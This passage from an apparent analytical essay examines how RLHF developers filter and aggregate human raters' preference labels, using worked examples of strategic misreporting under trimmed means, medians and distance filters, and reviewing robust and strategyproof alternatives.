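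Consistency checks are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters can't remember their answers. For 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250. The checks can't detect raters who consistently interpret the question differently from others. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

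### When honest sources differ widely

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches against deliberate deception. Several organisations jointly test whether a language model makes positive decisions at the same rate for two groups of people. Each auditor queries the model with its own data and reports only totals. Some auditors secretly work for the model's provider and invent totals that make the model look fair. Honest auditors' totals also differ from one another because, for example, a hospital and an employer see different people.

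The researchers simulated 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones, and counted how often an unfair model passed as fair. The trimmed mean dropped a fifth of the reports from each end. Their own method compares each auditor's new totals with that auditor's earlier ones. New totals that are S standard deviations from what the earlier ones predict get a weight of $1/(1+S)^2$, with S capped at 8.

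| How unfair the model was | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | Comparison with own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderately | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Slightly | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

The trimmed mean did well on the most unfair model and badly on the others. Even with no dishonest auditors, the moderately unfair model passed in 15 percent of runs under the median and 20 percent under the trimmed mean, because both give too little weight to honest auditors with unusual data. The median's error in the estimated gap was below 0.03 when the auditors' data were nearly alike, but it reached 0.26 with ten honest auditors whose data were very different, which is more than the true gap of 0.148.

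The comparison with raters is limited because auditors are estimating a fact about a whole population, and the correct answer pools all their data, while a panel choosing a policy may have no such answer. The method based on past reports also works because these attackers keep changing their totals to cancel out the honest ones. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who stay consistent can evade this kind of detector. A rater who exaggerates in the same direction from the first day would likewise show no suspicious change in past reports.

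### Using a known gap between two models

Repeated items and test questions work for hired raters, but a company cannot easily give them to ordinary users who choose between two answers to their own question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. Suppose people in general prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ. A user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, then picks it with probability

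$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

μ is the probability that a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, and the developer can estimate it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user who clicks at random should pick it about 25 times. The method alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across users and estimating each user's level, until the two estimates are consistent. The developer then trains only on data from users who seem attentive.

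In the main tests, 400 simulated users judged 50 pairs each, and the developer kept the 80 percent who looked most attentive. With one set of prompts and one mix of users, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 58 to 64 percent. With another set, the win rate rose only from 67 to 68 percent. When both answers in a pair came from the same model, filtering did not help, because attentive and careless users both split their choices evenly.

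The formula does not account for a sincere user with unusual taste. Someone who likes short answers might prefer the weaker model 60 percent of the time and pick the stronger one 20 times in 50. The formula predicts at least 25 for any attentiveness between 0 and 1, so the closest fit is 0, and this user looks like a random clicker. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they used a single reward model for the tastes of all attentive users. Cai and Li suggest grouping users whose questions differ. Grouping them by taste might help dissenters too, but the developer would need a separate μ for each group.

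### Keeping every label and assuming some are wrong

Some methods remove nobody and instead correct the training for an assumed rate of error. One that Cai and Li cite is *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, which deals with training a policy directly on noisy comparisons. The basic correction is simple if every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped. When a share p of raters truly prefer A, the observed share is q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and so

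$$p=\frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

With an error rate of 10 percent, if 70 percent of labels favour A, the corrected share for A is 75 percent. If 90 percent favour A, the corrected share is 100 percent, so a sincere minority of one in ten disappears even though the developer has removed no raters.

The correction also does little against people who lie in the same direction. Suppose 55 percent of honest raters prefer A, but someone has bribed a tenth of the panel to choose B. Only 49.5 percent of the labels then favour A, and the formula corrects this to 49.4 percent, so B still wins. For any assumed error rate between 0 and 50 percent, the correction widens the existing majority in the labels, so it can never reverse the result.

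Developers who fear coordinated lying have to allow for the worst case. If up to a tenth of the labels could be corrupt in any direction, and 49.5 percent of all labels favor A, support for A among the honest raters could be anywhere from 44 to 55 percent. No calculation from the labels alone can determine which option most honest raters prefer, but a cautious method can avoid relying on that comparison.

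### What the raters are there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and each supports different filters.

The case for screening raters by agreement is strong when they extend the designers' own judgment. Coyne gives the example of choosing whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. The company is entitled to its own taste, and a rater who keeps departing from it adds errors. The case is weaker when the designers want to follow somebody else's standard. If they want the model to respect what a community finds offensive, a rater who disagrees with them may be the better guide. This tension appears in InstructGPT's selection process, in which researchers tested candidates against their own judgments but also asked them which cultural groups they could judge.

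If ratings are treated as evidence, a filter should keep the raters whose evidence is good. On a medical question such as a drug dose, agreement is a useful sign, but a qualified minority can be right, so credentials and test questions are safer grounds for filtering. People in a particular situation may also notice harms that outsiders miss. When the ratings are evidence of what a population prefers, filtering by agreement directly biases the estimate. If 30 percent of people find a response offensive and the filter removes half of them, the measured share falls to about 18 percent. Removing random clicks is still justified, because they don't reflect anyone's preference.

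If raters have authority because they represent the public, their ratings should count whether or not they are right. Coyne thinks this view suits politically controversial questions, and finds it incoherent to treat raters as stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing. A developer can still exclude duplicate accounts, which would give one person several votes. But if attention checks remove a quarter of recruits, and more from some groups than others, the panel is no longer representative unless the developer recruits replacements from the same groups. Coyne also warns that a company might advertise public input while its selection process leaves the designers in control.

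One dataset can involve all three roles, so Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. A developer could then screen raters by agreement on tone but not on political judgments. The instructions would also have to differ. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told clearly whose standard to apply. If two raters apply different standards, they are answering different questions, but a filter may still count their answers as disagreement.

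### Paying people to agree

Filters also affect the answers of the raters who stay. Suppose a rater thinks a response is harmful but expects a 70 percent chance that the majority will call it harmless. If the developer pays a one-dollar bonus for matching the majority, an honest answer earns 30 cents on average and a false one earns 70 cents. The bonus gives a reason to misreport only to raters who believe they are in the minority, because those who expect the majority to agree with them lose nothing by being honest.

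The threat of losing work has the same effect. On a platform where clients demand a 95 percent approval rate, a worker at that threshold needs 19 approvals to make up for one rejection. If clients reject work for disagreeing, workers are safer saying what the client seems to want. Munir and colleagues conclude in their review that precarious workers put compliance ahead of honest judgment to avoid financial penalties. The review does not measure how often this happens, and an experiment that varied only the rule for keeping raters would give better evidence.

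HelpSteer3-Preference hints that raters adapt to whoever manages them. One contractor's raters tended to say that one response was clearly better, while another's gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger judgments. They also note that the second contractor's questions may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses.

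Conformity makes an agreement filter look better than it is. Once raters learn to predict the majority's answer and give it, agreement rises and fewer of them fail the check, so the panel appears more reliable. The developer would see the same data if dissenters had changed their minds.

Paying raters for correct answers to factual test questions, or for giving the same answer to a repeated item, gives them less reason to misreport their opinions. Raters can still game both methods. A rater who always chooses the longer response will answer repeated items consistently, and one who recognises the test questions can answer only those carefully.

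## Does the result about outliers carry over to reward models?

Deligkas and colleagues proved their theorem for a point on a line. Applying it to reward models takes an argument with five premises:

1. Raters' reports, and the outcomes they lead to, are points on a line.
2. Each rater's preferences over those outcomes are single-peaked.
3. The developer fixes the number of outliers, z, before seeing the reports.
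4. The developer wants to serve only the n − z raters nearest the outcome.
5. A rule's worst case is what matters.

If all five hold, the best guarantee a strategyproof training method can give gets worse as more raters are left out. When n is even, that guarantee is n/(n − 2z).

Deligkas and colleagues do not discuss reward models, and Kleine Buening and colleagues do not discuss leaving raters out. The table's conclusions about weights and policies and the worked examples with humour weights are deductions from the two papers' assumptions, not published results.

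| Premise | One scalar rating | Reward weight | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a line | Yes | With one feature only | With one feature only |
| Single-peaked preferences | Often | No, flat on each side of zero | Yes with one feature, with peaks at the ends |
| Number of outliers fixed | Sometimes | Not if the filter uses a cutoff | Possible in principle |
| Serve only the rest | Depends on the raters' role | Depends on the raters' role | Not if raters represent users |
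| Worst case matters | Most when few raters judge each item | Depends on how lopsided the weights are | Theorem's bad cases need two or more features |

### From ratings to policies

The theorem fits best when the outcome is a point on the rating scale, such as the strictness level a chatbot will apply. A reward weight is also a number, but a rater may not care how far the combined weight is from their own. Suppose again that humour is the only feature and can range from −1 to 1, so that a positive combined weight makes humour 1 and a negative one makes it −1. A rater whose own weight is 1.5 is then equally happy with a combined weight of 0.1, 1.5 or 100, because all three make humour 1.

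The policy itself comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. A rater with a positive weight on humour wants it at 1 and likes lower levels less, so the rater's preference is single-peaked, with the peak at the end of the line. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards are linear in the features, a rater's ideal outcome lies at a corner of the set of achievable outcomes.

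Training usually also penalises the policy for moving far from the starting model. If a rater dislikes such moves exactly as much as the developer does, the preference over weights gets a proper peak. Let θ be the rater's weight, w the combined weight and h the average humour that training produces. For the idealised policy that multiplies each response's old probability by an exponential of its reward, the rater's satisfaction U changes at the rate

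$$\frac{dU}{dw}=(\theta-w)\,\frac{dh}{dw}$$

Humour never falls as w increases, so satisfaction rises until w reaches θ and falls after that. Moulin's theorem then applies to the weights unchanged. The case is fragile, though, because a rater who cares only about humour still wants w as high as possible.

### One feature reverses the result and two restore it

Suppose raters care only about humour, and all equally strongly. Every ideal point is then at −1 or 1, and the median picks the majority's end. That end also has the lowest trimmed cost for every z below n/2, because the minority is still the smaller side after z of its members are left out. The ratio is therefore 1 however many raters the developer leaves out. On a line, the median does badly only when raters are in at least three places.

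If some raters care more than others, leaving people out can even improve the guarantee. Measure each rater's cost by the reward they lose compared with their ideal, and let the weights range in size from 1 to B. For an odd number of raters, the majority's choice then costs at most

$$B\,\frac{(n-1)/2-z}{(n+1)/2-z}$$

times the minimum, or is optimal if this number is below 1. With five raters and B = 3, the limit is 2 when everyone counts and 1.5 when z = 1. When z = 2, the majority's choice is always optimal. This happens because the raters whom the objective leaves out are the ones who lose most, and their losses were what made the majority's choice look bad.

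A second feature brings the original problem back. Suppose two raters want little humour and little detail, one wants little humour and much detail, and two want much of both. A majority vote on each feature gives little humour and much detail, which matches the third rater's preferences and differs from each of the others' on one feature. With z = 2, the trimmed cost of this result is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while the trimmed cost of setting both features high is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The ratio of 2 is what the theorem gives for five raters and two outliers, because the three combinations behave like three evenly spaced points on a line, and more features reproduce longer lines in the same way.

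The example shows that the theorem's bad cases also exist for reward models. But it covers only feature-by-feature voting, and another strategyproof method might do better on it, so it remains unproved that no strategyproof rule for reward models can avoid these cases.

### How many outliers, and whom the developer serves

Some projects do fix the number of reports they discard, as NVIDIA's did when it kept the three closest marks on each item. A cutoff such as 75 percent agreement instead removes however many raters fall below it. The risk with a fixed number is that the developer sets it too low. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) notes that corrupted reports can push a trimmed mean up without limit if they outnumber the reports dropped from each end. For example, if a developer drops ten of 100 reports from each end and eleven saboteurs each report a million, one of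 their reports survives and adds 12,500 to the average. A rating scale with fixed limits prevents this, but estimated reward weights have no natural limits.

The fourth premise is the weakest for a model that serves the public. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences the developer wants to follow, and they count everyone's welfare. Developers seldom say what they intend. Coyne lists removing raters for unexpected answers as one of the basic design decisions in RLHF, and finds that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all. Even a developer who wants to exclude only careless and malicious raters would have the wrong objective, because the trimmed cost leaves out whoever is furthest away and still counts careless raters near the middle.

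Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The researchers did not find that pattern in their four datasets, but it is easy to produce on a small panel.

### Exaggeration under a trimmed mean

Five raters' weights for humour are −1, −1, −1, 1.5 and 3. The developer drops one weight from each end and averages the rest. With honest reports, the average of −1, −1 and 1.5 is about −0.17, so the policy sets humour to −1. If the rater whose weight is 1.5 reports 10, the rule drops the 10 and keeps the 3. The average rises to about 0.33, the policy sets humour to 1, and that rater's reward rises from −1.5 to 1.5. The median is −1 in both cases.

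Any report above 2 would have been enough. When two responses differ by one unit of humour, a rater with a weight of 1.5 picks the funnier one 82 percent of the time, and a rater with a weight of 2 picks it 88 percent of the time. Over 50 comparisons, that is 41 choices against 44, a difference that often arises by chance, so a developer who looked for extreme raters would not find this one.

The lie also raises the panel's average reward, from −0.3 with humour at −1 to 0.3 with humour at 1. Using the median here removes the incentive to lie but loses that gain. The plain mean of the honest weights is 0.3, so it would have chosen humour at 1, but any of the three raters at −1 could then reverse the choice by reporting a weight below −2.5. Hernando-Veciana compares rules only on symmetric data, because on lopsided data the mean, trimmed mean and median generally disagree and none is the natural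 choice. These five weights are lopsided, so the developer has to decide whether strong feelings should count for more.

Leaving one rater out of the objective settles that question in favour of the median, which is −1 here. With humour at −1, the two raters who like it lose 3 and 6 compared with their ideal, a total of 9. With humour at 1, the other three lose 2 each, a total of 6. Without the rater who loses most in each case, the totals are 3 at −1 and 4 at 1.

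If everyone exaggerates, as Louis and colleagues found people do under partial trimming, and only the sign of the result counts, then the mean, trimmed mean and median all give the same result as a majority vote. Suppose weights can run from −10 to 10 and all five raters report the end they prefer, with three choosing −10 and two choosing 10. The mean is −2, the trimmed mean is −3.3 and the median is −10, so all three rules set humour to −1.

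### Moderation under a distance filter

A developer could instead remove the weights furthest from the median. Suppose the weights are −9, −8, −1, 1 and 1. A filter that drops two of them removes the −9 and the −8. The mean and the median of the remaining −1, 1 and 1 are both positive, so humour goes to 1. Three of the five raters wanted less humour, two of them very strongly, but the two who wanted more decide the policy. The average reward is −3.2, when it could have been 3.2.

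The rater at −8 can prevent this by reporting −1. The filter then drops the −9 and one of the 1s, and the remaining −1, −1 and 1 give a negative result. Any report between −3 and −1 works. To give such a report, the rater has to pick the funnier response, which they dislike, between 5 and 27 percent of the time when two responses differ by one unit of humour, instead of almost never. Taking the median of all five weights would have produced the better policy without anyone lying.

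In the example, whether the trimmed objective favours more or less humour also depends on what the developer measures. If the measure is distance between weights, with z = 2, the trimmed cost is 4 at the median of −1 and 2 at 1, so the objective favours more humour. It favours less humour if the developer measures reward lost, because low humour harms only two raters, both of whom the objective leaves out, while high humour harms three.

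The same panel can give some raters a reason to understate their views and others a reason to exaggerate. The first five raters had weights of −1, −1, −1, 1.5 and 3. If the developer drops any weight more than 3 away from the median and averages the rest, the filter removes the 3 and the average is about −0.38. The rater at 3 can report 2 instead, which passes the filter and raises the average to 0.1. This rater gains by understating, unlike the rater at 1.5, who gained by exaggerating under the trimmed mean. A rater at −1 can then make the average negative again by exaggerating to −2, which is well inside the cutoff.

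Groups can exploit a distance filter more directly. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates a scheme that pays people to evaluate language models and gives little weight to submissions far from the median of their batch. About 3 percent of the submissions earned almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that coordinated submissions can agree with one another and still be biased. If three of five accounts collude, they determine the median, and the filter then removes the two honest raters.

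### Would raters behave this way?

Raters may not know the rule, but that does more to stop them from moderating their reports than from exaggerating them. Under a mean or a trimmed mean, a higher report never lowers the combined weight. With one feature, a rater who wants more humour cannot lose by reporting the maximum, and needs no information about anyone else to do so. To moderate a report, a rater has to guess where the centre of the panel lies. A strategyproof rule does not have to be kept secret. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that under a random dictatorship, honesty is optimal even for raters who do not know how much influence they have, as long as that influence does not depend on their reports.

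One rater among thousands has very little effect, but enlarging a panel can be harder than changing the formula, as Eisl and colleagues point out for banks. The small effects of individual exaggerations also add up. If 600 raters have a weight of −1 and 400 have a weight of 1, the mean is −0.2. If each of the 400 reports a weight of 2 instead, each moves the mean by only 0.001, but together they raise it to 0.2.

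The closest evidence on whether people would bother to misreport comes from other fields. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* cites the clothing company Zara, which forecast demand partly from store managers' requests for stock. Managers often inflated those requests when popular items were scarce. The paper also cites a laboratory study in which people misreported more under ordinary least squares than under a strategyproof line-fitting method. Many paid raters lack the clear stake in the result that Zara's managers had.

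A better reply is that filters need not be based on a rater's distance from the others. Filtering raters with factual test questions, for example, gives them little reason to misstate their opinions. Checking whether raters answer repeated comparisons consistently is less safe, because an honest rater with a weak preference often changes their answer. Someone who picks response A 60 percent of the time gives the same answer twice only 52 percent of the time. If they always picked A, they would pass every consistency check but exaggerate their preference.

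### Alternatives to deleting raters

A developer can keep every rater and cap how far each one moves the result. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study voting in which some participants are malicious and each scores only a few of the options. They require that no contributor change a score by more than a chosen amount L. One of their rules, the quadratically regularised median, in its simplest form picks the number m that minimises

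$$\frac{m^2}{2L}+\sum_i|m-x_i|$$

where the $x_i$ are the reports. The first term pulls the result towards zero unless enough raters pull it away. This rule belongs to Moulin's family, because it gives the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantom points spaced 2L apart around zero. It is therefore strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. With L = 0.1, the first panel of humour weights gives −0.1. If training penalises large changes, such a small weight barely alters the policy, which seems appropriate for a majority of one.

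A simpler cap limits the size of each weight before averaging. The table compares it with the other rules on both panels, using honest reports. Average welfare is highest with more humour on the first panel and less humour on the second.

| Rule | −1, −1, −1, 1.5, 3 | −9, −8, −1, 1, 1 | Example of a lie that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | −3.2 | A rater at −1 on the first panel reports −3 |
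| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | −0.17 | −2.67 | The rater at 1.5 reports 10 |
| Mean after dropping the two furthest from the median | −1 | 0.33 | The rater at −8 reports −1 |
| Mean of weights capped at 1 in size | −0.2 | −0.2 | None |
| Median | −1 | −1 | None |

The cap here is no larger than anyone's true weight, so the rule amounts to a majority vote and raters have no incentive to lie. With a cap of 2, the first panel's mean is 0.1 if everyone reports honestly, but a rater at −1 could make it negative by reporting −2. A low cap and the median both ignore how strongly raters feel, so both choose the worse policy on the first panel.

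Taking medians over raters has further drawbacks when there are several features. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs the box assumption, and without it no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best welfare for k raters. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* finds exactly how much is lost by requiring strategyproofness in a simpler problem. Each person reports one number, such as a score for one response, and wants the fitted model's prediction for that response to be close to their true number. No individual or group can gain by lying under the proposed rule, which minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors and gives more weight to reports where the model's prediction can easily change.

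For a model with d parameters, the best deterministic strategyproof rule guarantees a squared error of at most d + 1 times the minimum. The factor is 2 for a single constant, where the rule is the median, and 11 for ten parameters. If people care about the absolute error in their own prediction, a lottery that fits a few randomly chosen reports exactly lowers the factor for ten parameters to about 1.83. If they care about the squared error, no lottery improves the guarantee. The factor depends on the size of the model and not on the number of outliers, so the general guarantee would be too weak to be useful for a neural network with billions of parameters.

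A developer can also keep several reward functions instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studies collections of reward functions whose weighted votes on each pair of responses match the raters' split. It proves that functions far from mainstream judgments have limited weight in a well-matched collection, so a developer can remove them with little loss of accuracy. This removes extreme models without excluding any raters, but the theorem does not cover raters who lie to shift the split.

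Payment schemes can work alongside any of these rules. Rawat points to peer-prediction methods such as the Bayesian truth serum, which elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. Under the serum, raters earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, so a sincere minority view can still earn a reward. But a rater who cares enough about the policy might misreport anyway and give up the payment. Screening with test questions also needs to be combined with a rule such as the median, because strategic raters can pass the test.

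### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test trimming for reward models with raters who know the trimming rule and care about the resulting policy. Robust averages appear in work on preference training, but for other purposes. For instance, *SP^2DPO* (2026) suggests taking a median or trimmed mean over annotators to guard against one who occasionally produces an extreme value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists an unsolved problem: how to design incentives, sampling and aggregation together so that raters cannot steer a model.

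An example from finance shows why we shouldn't assume the answer. According to Krumer and colleagues, the international body of securities regulators recommended trimmed means in 2013, arguing that they reduce the incentive to manipulate, even though the theory is ambiguous and no field study had then compared panels with and without trimming.

An experiment could assign each rater a goal for the policy and pay them according to how well the trained policy meets it. One group would be told that the developer will use a mean, another a distance filter, and a third a median. Because the researchers would know every rater's true goal, they could directly measure how much raters exaggerate or moderate their reports. Repeating the experiment without announcing the rule would show how much secrecy helps.
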